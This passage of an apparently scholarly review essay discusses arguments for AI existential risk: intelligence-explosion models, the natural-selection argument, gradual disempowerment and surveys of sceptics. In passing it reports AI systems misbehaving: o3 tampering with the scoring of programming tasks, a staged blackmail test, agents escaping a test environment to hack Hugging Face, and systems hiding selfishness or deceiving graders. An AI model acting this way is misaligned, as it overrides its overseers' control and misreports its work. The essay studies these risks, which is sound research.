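He thinks diminishing returns may be the most serious obstacle of this kind. Suppose the first gain is 10% but each later gain is half the one before: 5%, 2.5%, and so on. The total, 1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × …, levels off near 1.21 however many generations there are. The two cases both begin with a gain of 10%, so nobody could distinguish them by looking only at the first generation.

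Even steady gains might not be fast. Chalmers suggests, for illustration, that AI++ might require 100 times human intelligence. With gains of 10% per generation, reaching that level would take 49 generations. That would last almost a century if each generation took two years, but about four years if each took a month.

The generations might also get shorter. If the first takes two years and each new designer works twice as fast as the last, an infinite number of generations fit into 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4 years. Physical limits would eventually stop this, but Chalmers doubts that human brains are anywhere near them.

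### Bostrom's equation and the crossover

Bostrom's version, in *Superintelligence*, is an equation:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Progress is fast when optimization power is high and recalcitrance is fairly low.

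At first, all the effort to improve an AI system comes from people. Bostrom's "crossover" is the point at which most of it comes from AI systems. After that, he argues, any increase in a system's capability proportionally increases the effort that goes into improving it further. Bales and colleagues point out that this is another proportionality thesis.

What happens after the crossover depends on recalcitrance. If optimization power is proportional to intelligence, *I*, the equation gives these results:

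| Recalcitrance as intelligence rises | Rate of improvement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Falls in proportion to 1/*I* | Proportional to *I*² | Each doubling takes half as long as the last, so intelligence becomes infinite in a finite time |
| Stays the same | Proportional to *I* | Intelligence doubles at regular intervals |
| Rises in proportion to *I* | Constant | Steady gains with no acceleration |
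| Rises in proportion to *I*² | Proportional to 1/*I* | Gains get slower and slower |

The crossover therefore doesn't guarantee an explosion. If the problem gets harder as quickly as AI systems get better, they could do all the research and progress would still be no faster than before.

Bostrom has several reasons for expecting recalcitrance to stay low or fall. Even if better algorithms are hard to find, developers can run a system on more hardware or give it more to read. He also expects optimization power to grow before the crossover, because promising systems will attract money and researchers.

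### What could prevent an explosion

Chalmers divides defeaters into situational and motivational ones. Situational defeaters are unfavourable circumstances, such as disasters or shortages of resources. Motivational defeaters are cases in which people or AI systems don't want to continue, or prevent others from continuing. He thinks motivational defeaters are more likely to stop an explosion.

Bales and colleagues are not much reassured by the first kind, since a disaster big enough to end AI progress permanently would probably be a global catastrophe itself. Their point holds for disasters but not for shortages, because a lack of electricity or computer chips could delay AI research for decades without hurting anybody.

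They also doubt that people will choose to stop, because developers are competing and no global organisation could enforce a permanent ban. When Chalmers discussed the question with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the US government would not prevent the creation of AI+, because a foreign power might then create it first.

AI systems might also refuse to create successors. Chalmers suggests that designers could make AI+ disinclined to do so, or that it might realise that successors were not in its interests. A supporter of the hypothesis could reply that one willing system would be enough for an intelligence explosion. That may be right if that system is the first AI+, but if others already exist, they might be able to control it.

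### Ranking intelligence and measuring it

Bales and colleagues add their own objection to the proportionality thesis, one they consider important and neglected. If design capacity increases in proportion to intelligence, one is always a constant multiple of the other. This makes sense only if we can multiply amounts of intelligence. We may only be able to rank them, saying that one system is more intelligent than another but not that it is 1.1 times as intelligent.

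For example, three systems might score 10, 11 and 12.1 for both intelligence and design capacity. Each scores 10% higher than the last on both measures, as the thesis requires. Squaring the intelligence scores gives 100, 121 and 146.41. The ranking is the same, but each system now scores 21% higher than the last for intelligence and still only 10% higher for design capacity. If intelligence can only be ranked, neither set of intelligence scores is more correct than the other, so there is no fact about whether the increases are proportionate.

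A supporter of the thesis can avoid this example by measuring design capacity by the intelligence of the best system that a designer could build. Squaring then changes both scales, so they remain proportionate. But other changes of scale still cause problems. Suppose that successive generations of machines show explosive growth, scoring 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. The same machines show diminishing returns on a logarithmic scale, where their scores become 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the gains are 100%, 50% and 33%.

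Chalmers anticipated this. He accepted that his argument would almost certainly fail on some rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one, so he restricted it to measures that fit our intuitions about intelligence. Those intuitions are probably not precise enough. Most people would agree that Einstein was more intelligent than a mouse, but few would have an opinion on whether he was fifty or five thousand times as intelligent.

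He also showed that the argument can replace intelligence with any ability that helps to produce more of itself, such as programming, if that ability is linked to others we care about. Bales and colleagues give the example of a system's ability to design and train deep learning systems. If that ability amplifies itself, and scientific ability rises with it, both could explode. But the measurement problem remains, because we would then need a scale for programming ability.

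### Thorstad's case against the hypothesis

In his reply to 26 commentaries on his article, Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none focused on the proportionality thesis. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2024) does focus on it, and the survey discusses an earlier version of that paper. Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI might get close to the human level. He disputes the assumption that growth would then remain extremely fast for a long time.

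He gives five reasons for doubt:

- **Burden of proof:** such unusual growth is implausible from the start, so it needs very strong evidence.
- **Harder ideas:** researchers make the easy discoveries first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs, but by the 2000s it led to fewer than one.
- **Bottlenecks:** if nine-tenths of a process can go faster and the rest can't, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast.
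- **Physical limits:** the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and they need a lot of energy.
- **Weak returns to computing power:** in chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power has led to only linear gains in performance.

Thorstad also warns against extending a curve into the future. For much of the twentieth century, the world's population grew at an accelerating rate, and a model from 1960 predicted that it would become infinite by 2026.

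Thorstad then turns to Chalmers's evidence for proportionality. Chalmers had pointed out that a fairly small difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person led to a very large difference in what they designed, since Turing designed a computer. Thorstad replies that this is one case from the beginning of computing, when many easy discoveries remained. He also objects that Chalmers confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but did not design computers.

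Thorstad's reply to Bostrom concerns Moore's law, the historical doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Bostrom supposes that a system's capacity doubles every 18 months while people put in roughly constant effort, which he says would fit the historical trend. Exponential growth under constant effort implies that recalcitrance is falling in proportion to 1/*I*, as in the first row of the table. Thorstad objects that the effort was not constant, citing an economic study that found that sustaining Moore's law took eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. He adds that the number of transistors is a poor measure of intelligence, since it grew about 33-million-fold in fifty years and few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

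These replies to Chalmers and Bostrom are convincing, but some of the general reasons are weaker. For example, the linear gains in chess and Go are gains in Elo rating. Every 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by ten, so a linear gain in rating is an exponential gain in odds. The survey's measurement problem therefore applies to Thorstad's argument too.

### The survey's partial defence

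Bales and colleagues agree with Thorstad that the proportionality thesis needs more evidence, but they think it is "less outlandish" than it may seem, for three reasons. More intelligent systems could help indirectly, for instance by giving human engineers ideas for a different system that is better at design. The improvement might take years of trial and error, and it need not be certain. And the thesis only has to hold for enough generations to reach AI++.

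The point about delay makes the thesis easier to believe but less useful. If every gain of 10% takes years of trial and error, 49 such gains could take a century or more. That might still count as a path to AI++, but it would hardly be the "rapid" improvement that the survey's definition of the Singularity Hypothesis requires.

The last point is stronger, because returns can diminish and still add up to a lot. Suppose that the first gain is again 10%, but each later gain is only 3% smaller than the one before it, instead of half the size. Intelligence then levels off at about 26 times its starting value, rather than 1.21 times. Thorstad is right that even slowly diminishing returns would eventually end the growth. But whether that would happen before AI systems became dangerous depends on how quickly returns diminish, and we can't learn that about AI research from his historical examples.

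His point about harder ideas also covers only how much progress a fixed amount of research produces, whereas in an intelligence explosion the amount of research would be growing. Moore's law lasted for decades even though each doubling became harder, because companies kept hiring more people and spending more money. AI systems might add to research effort in the same way. The question is whether they would add to it faster than the problems get harder, and neither Chalmers nor Thorstad settles that. Bales and colleagues conclude that neither side has made a fully convincing case, which was fair in 2024, when hardly anyone had measured how much AI speeds up AI research.

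### Measuring the loop in 2026

Some measurements have become available in the two years since the survey. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines when progress in AI would keep accelerating even if developers stopped adding people and computing power. It disputes Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, because one might not if ideas get harder to find or some other input runs short.

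In their model, better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems help researchers find better algorithms. Progress keeps accelerating if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

The threshold resembles the one in Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear pile, but economists can try to estimate these numbers.

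The first number measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computing power it takes to train a system to a given level, has roughly tripled every year, and so have the inputs to research. Cunningham and colleagues therefore put the return to research at about 1. At that value, research effort must triple each time efficiency triples to keep the pace of progress steady.

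They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Their estimate of the third number, 6.5, implies that tripling algorithmic efficiency raises the score by about 7 points. For the loop to sustain itself, those 7 points have to triple research effort, so each point must add about 15%. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from engineers' reports that each point has been adding about 9% since the launch of coding agents. At that rate, 7 points don't quite double research effort. They conclude that AI has not reached self-sustaining acceleration, although the effect appears to be getting stronger.

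The result is very sensitive to the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues mention another estimate of that rate, tenfold a year. If that were right and nothing else changed, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below their estimate of 9%. But research inputs may now be growing much faster than threefold a year, which would raise the threshold. In a note published by METR (2026), where two of the economists work, they call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration". Treating the gap between 9% and 15% as a safety margin would therefore be a mistake.

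The calculation also partly answers the survey's objection about measurement. If we squared the capability scale, the effect of algorithms on capability would double, from 6.5 to 13, and the effect of capability on research effort would halve, so their product would stay the same. Capability is a middle step between algorithmic efficiency and research effort, which both have real units, such as the computing power needed for training and dollars. We can therefore ask whether algorithms will keep improving faster and faster without deciding what it means to be twice as intelligent. Whether capability itself accelerates still depends on the scale.

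### What developers report

AI researchers now rely heavily on AI, according to developers' own figures. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's staff used early chatbots to write short pieces of code, which they copied out by hand, and later used agents that could edit whole files. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article on that report, cites its figures that Claude writes 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before the company previewed its coding agent, and that code output per person has risen eightfold.

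However, a system that writes long programs can increase the number of lines of code without making research any faster. When researchers estimate their own productivity, they report smaller gains. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of technical workers in which people thought AI had made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and an Anthropic document that gives a figure of roughly 4 times. These estimates may also be wrong, since people are judging how long the work would have taken without AI.

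Willison (2026) describes a chart of spending figures published by OpenAI, in which the median researcher's use of coding agents cost almost nothing in February 2026, about $150 a day by June and about $600 a day by late August. He guesses that the last jump came when employees got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. The chart shows that OpenAI finds the agents worth paying for, but it does not measure research output.

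METR has run a more direct test, using a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants had made training 33 times as fast in 82 steps, an average gain of about 4% a step. Two of the most active contributors estimated that a further 1% gain took roughly 16 hours of work, mostly on ideas that failed. METR gave six AI models a version that people had already improved 77 times, and up to $10,000 each to spend on computing. The Decoder reports that AI agents have made only small contributions so far. The test was demanding because people had already found the easy improvements, but a long intelligence explosion would require this kind of work.

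*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) starts from the common observation that AI agents contribute to research but pick only the low-hanging fruit. It compares an agent to a robot that helps pick apples. If the robot can reach only the lower branches, it speeds up the harvest until those branches are empty. Today's productivity gains are therefore compatible with Thorstad's view that growth will slow down. The intelligence explosion hypothesis requires agents that can solve harder problems as the easier ones run out.

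### How an explosion could lead to power-seeking

An intelligence explosion would not be a catastrophe in itself. Chalmers thought it might cure every known disease and end poverty. Bales and colleagues connect it with power-seeking in two ways. Power-seeking could cause the explosion, if a misaligned system improves itself because greater ability would help it achieve its goals. Or the explosion could come first, if people set out to build better AI and the process gets out of control, producing a supercapable system with goals that nobody intended.

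The second route needs fewer assumptions, and Peter Salib's doubts about self-improvement are a problem only for the first. The second also looks more like what is happening in 2026, when companies openly use AI to build better AI. Anthropic warns that AI systems that can build their own successors might increase the risk that people lose control.

Power-seeking could be dangerous without an intelligence explosion, for example if many less capable systems cooperated. Thorstad accepts this, but thinks that anyone who gives up the Singularity Hypothesis has more to prove. If progress is slow, other companies and governments have time to catch up, so it is harder to see how one system could dominate the world. If AI systems are less powerful, someone has to explain how hacking or financial manipulation could permanently disempower humanity. And if the danger is further away, safety research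 on today's systems may be useless for later ones.

A fast explosion might also be a narrow one. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case in which AI systems become much better at improving algorithms, where it is easy to check whether an idea works, but not at most other economically valuable tasks. Chalmers had called this a correlation obstacle, meaning that the ability that amplifies itself may not bring the abilities that matter for science, politics or war. Such a system would be much less likely to take power than Bostrom's superintelligence. But Chalmers thought that a system brilliant at designing AI might still be able to build other systems with the abilities it lacked.

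## Arguments the 2024 survey left aside: natural selection and gradual loss of control

Besides misuse, the survey by Bales and colleagues leaves out two lines of argument that have prompted much discussion since 2023. According to the selection argument, competition will favour AI systems that are selfish or power-seeking, whatever their designers intend. In accounts of gradual disempowerment, people lose control of their societies bit by bit, without any AI system trying to take over.

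### The selection argument

The two main claims of *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) are that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both are true, the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish.

For the first claim he uses three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin. Natural selection occurs wherever a population has:

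- **Variation:** individuals differ in their traits.
- **Retention:** later versions resemble earlier ones.
- **Differential fitness:** some variants spread faster than others.

None of these three conditions requires genes. Web browsers, for example, meet all three. People abandoned Internet Explorer for better browsers such as Chrome, and Microsoft replaced it with Edge, which uses the same underlying technology as Chrome.

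AI systems seem to meet the conditions for natural selection easily. Armies, companies and private users want different things, so there will be many kinds of system. New versions resemble old ones because developers copy code, reuse training data and imitate their rivals. And users adopt some systems more than others.

Hendrycks also cites the Price equation, a general formula for how a trait changes from one generation to the next. If copying leaves the trait unaltered, the equation is:

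change in the average of *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) ÷ average *w*

Here *z* is how much of the trait an individual has and *w* is how many copies it leaves. If individuals with more of the trait leave more copies, the covariance, Cov(*w*, *z*), is positive and the trait spreads. If they leave fewer, the trait declines.

The second claim depends on what "selfish" means. Hendrycks calls a system selfish if it behaves in ways that spread its own information at the expense of others, whatever it intends. A lion that kills another male's cubs is selfish in this sense, because their mother will then mate again sooner. An AI system that takes somebody's job can also be selfish, even if it has no idea what a human is. The definition is so broad that it would probably include a spreadsheet program that put bookkeepers out of work. Proving that AI systems will be selfish would therefore not be enough to prove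 that they will be dangerous.

Hendrycks's more worrying examples are systems that spread because they have fewer moral constraints. Suppose one company tells its AI system never to break the law, while another tells its system not to get caught breaking it. The second system has more options, so it will tend to earn more, and other companies will copy it. A system that is easy to switch off is also less likely to survive than one that its owners have come to depend on. Systems that only appear useful may spread as well, since people reward an AI system for what they believe is true, and they may be wrong.

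Systems with loose constraints can become the majority with only a small advantage. If they start as 1% of all systems and leave 5% more copies per generation than the rest, they will be in the majority after 95 generations. With a new version every four months, that would take more than thirty years. Hendrycks expects generations to become much shorter once AI systems design their own successors, perhaps so short that several pass within minutes.

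People lose control in stages. At first, companies check their AI systems' work. After months without a mistake, they stop checking, set vaguer tasks, and give the systems access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Companies that refuse fall behind. Selfish systems then make themselves hard to remove, for instance by becoming part of power grids or financial systems. Once AI systems build the next generation, people have little say in what it will be like. One careful developer can't prevent this by building an altruistic system, because others will build less altruistic ones that outcompete it.

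Evolution has also produced cooperation, as when vampire bats share blood with members of their group that have failed to feed. Hendrycks doubts that the causes of cooperation in nature would protect us. Animals return favours while each has something to offer, but a far more capable AI system might need nothing from people. Animals also help their relatives. According to Hamilton's rule, a gene for helping spreads if *rb* > *c*, where *r* is the animals' relatedness, *b* is the benefit to the recipient and *c* is the cost to the helper. Hendrycks states this inequality the wrong way round, but the error doesn't affect his point, since our relatedness to an AI system is roughly zero and, as he notes, much lower than our relatedness to cows.

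Hendrycks also considers whether more intelligent systems would be more moral. This would protect us only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans, and AI systems act on them. He thinks it would be foolish to bet our future on all three.

Goertzel criticized the power-seeking argument on the grounds that the goals of real AI systems won't be a random selection from all possible goals. The selection argument partly answers this criticism, because Hendrycks thinks the goals and habits that matter are the ones that help a system spread. For the same reason, he rejects some familiar scenarios, such as the system obsessed with paperclips, which would do badly in competition with systems without that obsession.

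### Blind selection and breeding

In September 2024, *Philosophical Studies* published online *The Selfish Machine?*, a reply by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich. Its central example is dogs, which also meet Lewontin's conditions. They vary, they inherit their parents' traits, and some have more puppies than others. Yet many breeds are meek and obedient, because people killed the aggressive dogs or stopped them from breeding.

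They accept that AI development can meet the conditions but deny that we can infer selfishness from this. Lewontin's conditions are a minimum, and populations that meet them can evolve in very different ways. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith represents these differences with what he calls Darwinian spaces. Each dimension of the space is a respect in which a population can be more or less like a textbook case of natural selection. Three of the dimensions that Boudry and Friederich discuss are especially relevant to AI:

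| Dimension | Textbook natural selection | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Variation | Mostly small, undirected changes | Often large changes that engineers plan |
| Inheritance | From a few parents | From many sources, including rivals' products |
| Selection | Blind | By people who decide what to develop and release |

They think the most important difference is who does the selecting. A population is domesticated if people control its reproduction, and it goes feral if it escapes that control. House cats are only partly domesticated, since most of them choose their own mates. AI systems are much more thoroughly domesticated so far, since GPT-4, for example, did not produce GPT-5 by copying itself and competing in the wild.

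Boudry and Friederich therefore accuse Hendrycks of changing the meaning of "natural selection". They argue that he uses the minimal definition, which covers dog breeding, to show that natural selection will apply to AI, but needs blind selection to conclude that the resulting AIs will be selfish.

Hendrycks had anticipated this in an appendix. He argues that the distinction between natural and artificial selection isn't useful here, because competing developers have to choose whatever keeps them competitive, which may not be the safest option.

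Each side is partly right, because competition limits what developers can choose but doesn't guarantee that selfish systems will win. Which systems win depends on what customers and governments reward. In terms of the Price equation, the dispute is about whether the covariance is positive or negative. Suppose again that systems with loose constraints leave 5% more copies than the rest. If developers catch and withdraw 10% of these systems in each generation, the systems leave 1.05 × 0.9 = 0.945 times as many copies as the rest and gradually die out. If the systems are good at hiding and developers catch only 2%, the figure is 1.05 × 0.98 = 1.029, and the systems spread.

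Boudry and Friederich use the history of aviation to argue that competition can make a technology safer. Passengers care about safety, so airlines compete on it, and an airline that neglects it may go out of business. Lax security before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, although some critics had predicted that competition would lower its safety standards.

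The comparison with aviation is only partly reassuring. The people who die in most plane crashes are passengers, so passengers have a strong reason to demand safety. A company that buys a slightly riskier AI system gets all the profit but bears only a tiny share of the harm from a global catastrophe. Making safety profitable would therefore probably require regulation or liability law rather than customer demand.

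Boudry and Friederich mention two other reasons AI may be harder to regulate. It has far more uses than a reactor does, so regulators have more kinds of failure to anticipate. Engineers also often can't tell how a deep learning system produces its results. To this second point, Boudry and Friederich reply that breeders managed for centuries without knowing anything about genes, though they sometimes produced something unexpectedly harmful, such as a poisonous potato.

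An intelligent system might also work out what its breeders want and hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich call this objection nearly circular, because the system must already be selfish to have a reason to hide it. For the process to be Darwinian, selfishness would have to build up over many generations without the designers responding effectively, and Boudry and Friederich know of no good reason to expect that. They accept, though, that a deceptive system could cause a catastrophe in some other way.

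They also warn that domesticated AI systems could still be dangerous, since an army could breed them for lethality, just as people have bred dogs to fight. And they agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could become a grave danger if they ever compete and reproduce without human supervision. But even superintelligent systems might not evolve blindly, since they could plan their own development. This would preserve Boudry and Friederich's point about natural selection, but it would do little to ease worries about losing control.

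The reply appeared in the journal's special issue on AI safety, and the issue's editor thinks it shows that the evolutionary argument has serious problems. The editor gave this opinion in *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum under the username cdkg. The editor appears to be Kirk-Giannini, who wrote the *Philosophy Compass* survey with two co-authors. Boudry and Friederich thank Kirk-Giannini for his comments on their paper.

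### Systems that escape their breeders

Biologists joined the debate in April 2026 with *Evolvable AI*, by Viktor Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). Viktor Müller studies the evolution of viruses and is not the philosopher Müller who wrote the Stanford entry. *Evolvable AI* distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without human control. In a program called Tierra, for example, digital organisms compete for memory and processing time, and parasites evolve among them without anyone designing them.

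These categories are almost the same as Boudry and Friederich's, but the biologists think AI development is moving towards an ecosystem. Boudry quotes and answers their objections in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*. He made much the same case in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026).

Their main objection is that breeders select animals for traits such as fur colour, which don't affect how easy the animals are to control. AI developers select for intelligence, and we can control other species because we are more intelligent than they are. Boudry replies that chess computers have become far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. This is weak evidence, because a chess computer can only choose moves on a board. Modern AI agents write and run programs, so a more capable agent has more ways to get round a restriction.

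The biologists also point out that nobody centrally controls models that anyone can download and modify. A company may select for docility, but people who later adapt its model may select for attracting attention or evading filters. Boudry replies that breeding by many people is still breeding. Medieval farmers had no central programme either, and dogs became more varied because their breeders wanted different things. If somebody breeds an AI system to deceive people, Boudry blames the breeder. That seems a fair account of the cause, but blaming the breeder would not reduce the harm to the victims.

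The two sides also disagree about the deceptive behaviour researchers already observe in language models. Boudry thinks it is mostly storytelling, in which a model given a scenario about a rogue AI writes what a rogue AI would say. That may explain some of the staged tests, such as the blackmail test. It is less convincing as an explanation of why o3 tampered with the scoring of programming tasks, because nobody had asked it for a story.

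Boudry nevertheless concedes more than he and Friederich did in 2024. He now finds it plausible that some AI systems will eventually go feral, whether by accident or by deliberate release. They would be very hard to eliminate, because any imperfect attempt would leave the most resistant ones to reproduce, as antibiotics do with bacteria. He agrees with the biologists that self-replicating agents should probably be illegal.

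Boudry does not expect feral AI systems to end the world. He points out that computer viruses and antivirus software have been in an arms race for decades without a real catastrophe, and that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. Loyal AI systems could also help to hunt the feral ones. In a footnote, he acknowledges the awkward exception of humans, who drove several large animals to extinction because we were so much more intelligent. He answers that feral AI systems would face loyal AI systems as well as people, so his optimism depends on the loyal ones being roughly as capable as the feral ones. One of his readers added, as a further reason for hope, that feral dogs are still friendlier than wolves because their ancestors were domesticated, and feral AI systems would have domesticated ancestors too.

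PNAS published a shorter version of Boudry's case in July 2026, followed by a reply from the biologists. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry reports that they appealed to the precautionary principle and argued that deception already emerges from training. He answers that a deceptive moth benefits its genes, whereas a language model in use gains nothing from deceiving anyone, because its future copies don't depend on the deception. During training, however, if a false answer fools the people or programs that score it, similar answers become more likely, so deception can spread without the model having any interest in survival.

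Boudry also claims that if nobody asks today's language models for anything, they will "just sit there impassively until the end of time". One reader replied with an incident from July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's investigation found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. The incident doesn't refute Boudry's literal claim, because someone had given these agents a task, but it does show that agents can go far beyond their instructions while carrying them out. It gives little support to the selection argument, because these agents did not become aggressive through generations of competition.

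### Losing control without a takeover

Much of Hendrycks's account would still hold if no AI system were selfish in the ordinary sense. Companies would still hand decisions over to AI systems to keep up with competitors, and people would find it hard to regain control of them. Several writers have developed this possibility into a separate argument.

One version is Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk, which builds up from smaller harms. The philosopher Toby Ord, by contrast, writes that an existential catastrophe must by its nature be "the decisive moment of human history". The harms in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* are usually classed as ethical or social risks, and they lead to catastrophe once they pass a critical threshold. Suppose fake videos have destroyed trust in the news, AI-assisted hacking is constant and automation has left many people poor. None of these alone would end civilisation,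 but a society weakened by all three might not survive a pandemic or a long power cut it could otherwise have coped with.

The accumulative hypothesis makes it easier to see how ordinary AI could contribute to a catastrophe, but harder to show that the catastrophe would be existential. Many societies have collapsed without endangering humanity, and their neighbours or descendants rebuilt. An accumulative risk is existential only if the collapse is worldwide and nobody recovers from it. The hypothesis is also hard to test, since almost any social harm from AI could count as a contribution to collapse.

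*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how people could lose influence without a collapse. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they depend on people. For example, a government that needs workers, taxpayers and soldiers has a reason to keep them healthy and reasonably content. If AI systems could do the work and fight the wars, and companies that used them paid most of the taxes, this reason would disappear. People might still vote, but they would have less to bargain with.

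Losses in one area could also cause losses in another. Companies that no longer needed workers could use their wealth to influence politics, and governments could then change the law in ways that made workers matter even less. Kulveit and colleagues think this could happen without hostile AI systems or any single dramatic advance in AI capabilities.

Bales and colleagues listed voluntary handover as one way for power-seeking systems to get power, which is a problem only if the systems later misuse it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the handover is itself the danger. People in general could lose their influence even if each AI system did exactly what its owner wanted, so making individual systems obedient would not be enough. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes a related point by listing accumulative risk among several independent dangers. A country that built and aligned the first AGI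 would still face the dangers other than misalignment.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents one version of gradual disempowerment as a chain of events in which AI becomes capable, businesses adopt it widely, people lose their jobs, and they can no longer afford what they need to survive. The paper suggests managing much of the risk late in the chain, for instance by ensuring that people's needs are met. A guaranteed income would prevent starvation, but people living on it would depend on whoever paid it, and they would not regain the influence they had when others needed their work.

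Whether a comfortable but powerless future would be a catastrophe depends on the definition. People who restrict existential risk to extinction would not count it, since nobody need die, but Bales and colleagues would if the loss of control threatened human autonomy or potential. The hardest claim to establish is that the loss would be permanent, because people would have years to notice what was happening and would still have votes and property for much of that time. But each handover of control might benefit the people who made it, so there might never be an obvious moment to stop.

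*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises both Kasirzadeh's account and that of Kulveit and colleagues. It argues that gradual scenarios assume AI progress will continue without interruption. This assumption is weaker than an intelligence explosion, but still important. If progress stopped while AI systems still depended on people for much of their work, people would keep some of their bargaining power. Kulveit and colleagues' argument therefore requires a long series of smaller advances, though not a sudden one.

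### Two broader lists

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which Hendrycks co-wrote, aims to list the dangers more completely. It sorts them by cause into four groups: malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs. The first two roughly match Vold and Harris's categories of misuse and structural risk. The other two split accidents into those caused mainly by a failure in the organisation, such as a company letting a dangerous model leak, and those caused mainly by a fault in the AI system's goals.

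This classification suits the selection argument better than the *Philosophy Compass* survey does. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* presents natural selection as part of the AI race and takes most of that discussion from Hendrycks's earlier paper, so it restates the argument rather than assessing it independently. No philosophy survey published since 2024 appears to treat selection as a separate family of arguments. Philosophers have discussed it mainly in papers devoted to it, such as Boudry and Friederich's.

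*Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Grace and Young 2024), written for the research group AI Impacts, lists lines of reasoning instead of causes and gives each argument a short summary and some objections. The first is close to the power-seeking argument in the *Philosophy Compass* survey. One listed objection is that the same reasoning seems to apply to corporations, which have not destroyed us. Other arguments concern people handing over decisions to better decision-makers, competition among many agents, and expert opinion.

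AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* warns that some of the ten arguments describe the same path to the same disaster in different terms, so they are not ten independent pieces of evidence. Suppose a reader starts with a 1% probability of catastrophe, and each independent argument doubles the odds. Ten independent arguments would raise the odds 1,024-fold, to a probability of about 91%, but if the ten amounted to only two, the odds would rise fourfold, to a probability of about 4%.

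Grace and Young invited readers to vote on each argument and also polled members of the American public. Grace's *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* calls the public poll "small and scrappy". The first results were so confusing that Grace and Young ran it four times in all.

In the comments, one reader thought that at least half of the arguments were very poorly defined, and another that all of the risks could cause harm but none was existential. A reader who was worried about AI thought that none of the ten arguments explained why very well, and told the authors to keep looking. In a long reply, *Ten counter-arguments that AI is (not) an existential risk (for now)*, an AI researcher accepted that the risk is real but argued that it is far enough in the future for work on capabilities and safety to continue together.

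Another reader, commenting on the AI Impacts blog, found the list useful but complained that it doesn't separate whether an existential catastrophe is possible from whether it is likely. This reader had often voted no because the arguments didn't show that a catastrophe was likely, and might have voted differently if asked whether one was possible.

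## Reviews of the sceptical arguments and hidden assumptions, 2023 to 2026

Grace and Young listed objections beneath each argument for concern, but a few other reviews start from the objections, or from the assumptions behind the case for concern. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2026), in *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk*, point out that sceptics mostly make their case in interviews, opinion pieces and social media posts. Scholars have hardly developed that case, with a few exceptions such as Müller and Cannon's paper on orthogonality. A reviewer therefore has to decide how far to reconstruct arguments that sceptics have not written out in full.

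### Sorting sceptics by their mistakes

Vemir Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy made a very large collection of sceptical arguments in *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023), a successor to the survey of doubters that Yampolskiy had written alone in 2021. It cites more than 120 sources, many of them blog posts and newspaper articles. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy distinguish denialists, who dismiss the danger altogether, from sceptics, who accept that there is some risk but doubt how large it is. Their main classification cuts across this distinction and sorts the arguments by "the type of mistaken thinking involved". These are some of the categories:

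| Category | What sceptics claim | The survey's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Superintelligence is decades or centuries away, so safety work can wait | Safety work may take even longer |
| Uncertainty | We don't understand intelligence well enough to study the danger | We can prepare for things that are hard to predict |
| Priorities | Bias, unemployment, war and climate change matter more | People can work on both, and a safe superintelligence might help with the rest |
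| Impossibility | Nobody will ever build a superintelligence | Many things computers do today once seemed impossible |
| Control | AI is only a tool, so any danger comes from people | A powerful tool in the wrong hands is dangerous, and people may lose control of it |
| Faith | AI will be kind, or researchers will fix problems as they arise | Intelligence doesn't guarantee kindness, and some mistakes may be irreversible |
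| "Negative anthropocentricism" | Machines lack the emotions or bodies that a dangerous agent needs | A heat-seeking missile doesn't need to feel aggression |
| Authority | Only people who build AI are qualified to judge it | Someone can understand the danger of biological weapons without working in a laboratory |

The sceptics in the table have little in common. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy find it paradoxical that sceptics call some things impossible yet treat the outcomes they want as guaranteed, but these views often belong to different people. If one person thinks superintelligence is impossible and another expects it to be kind, neither is contradicting themselves.

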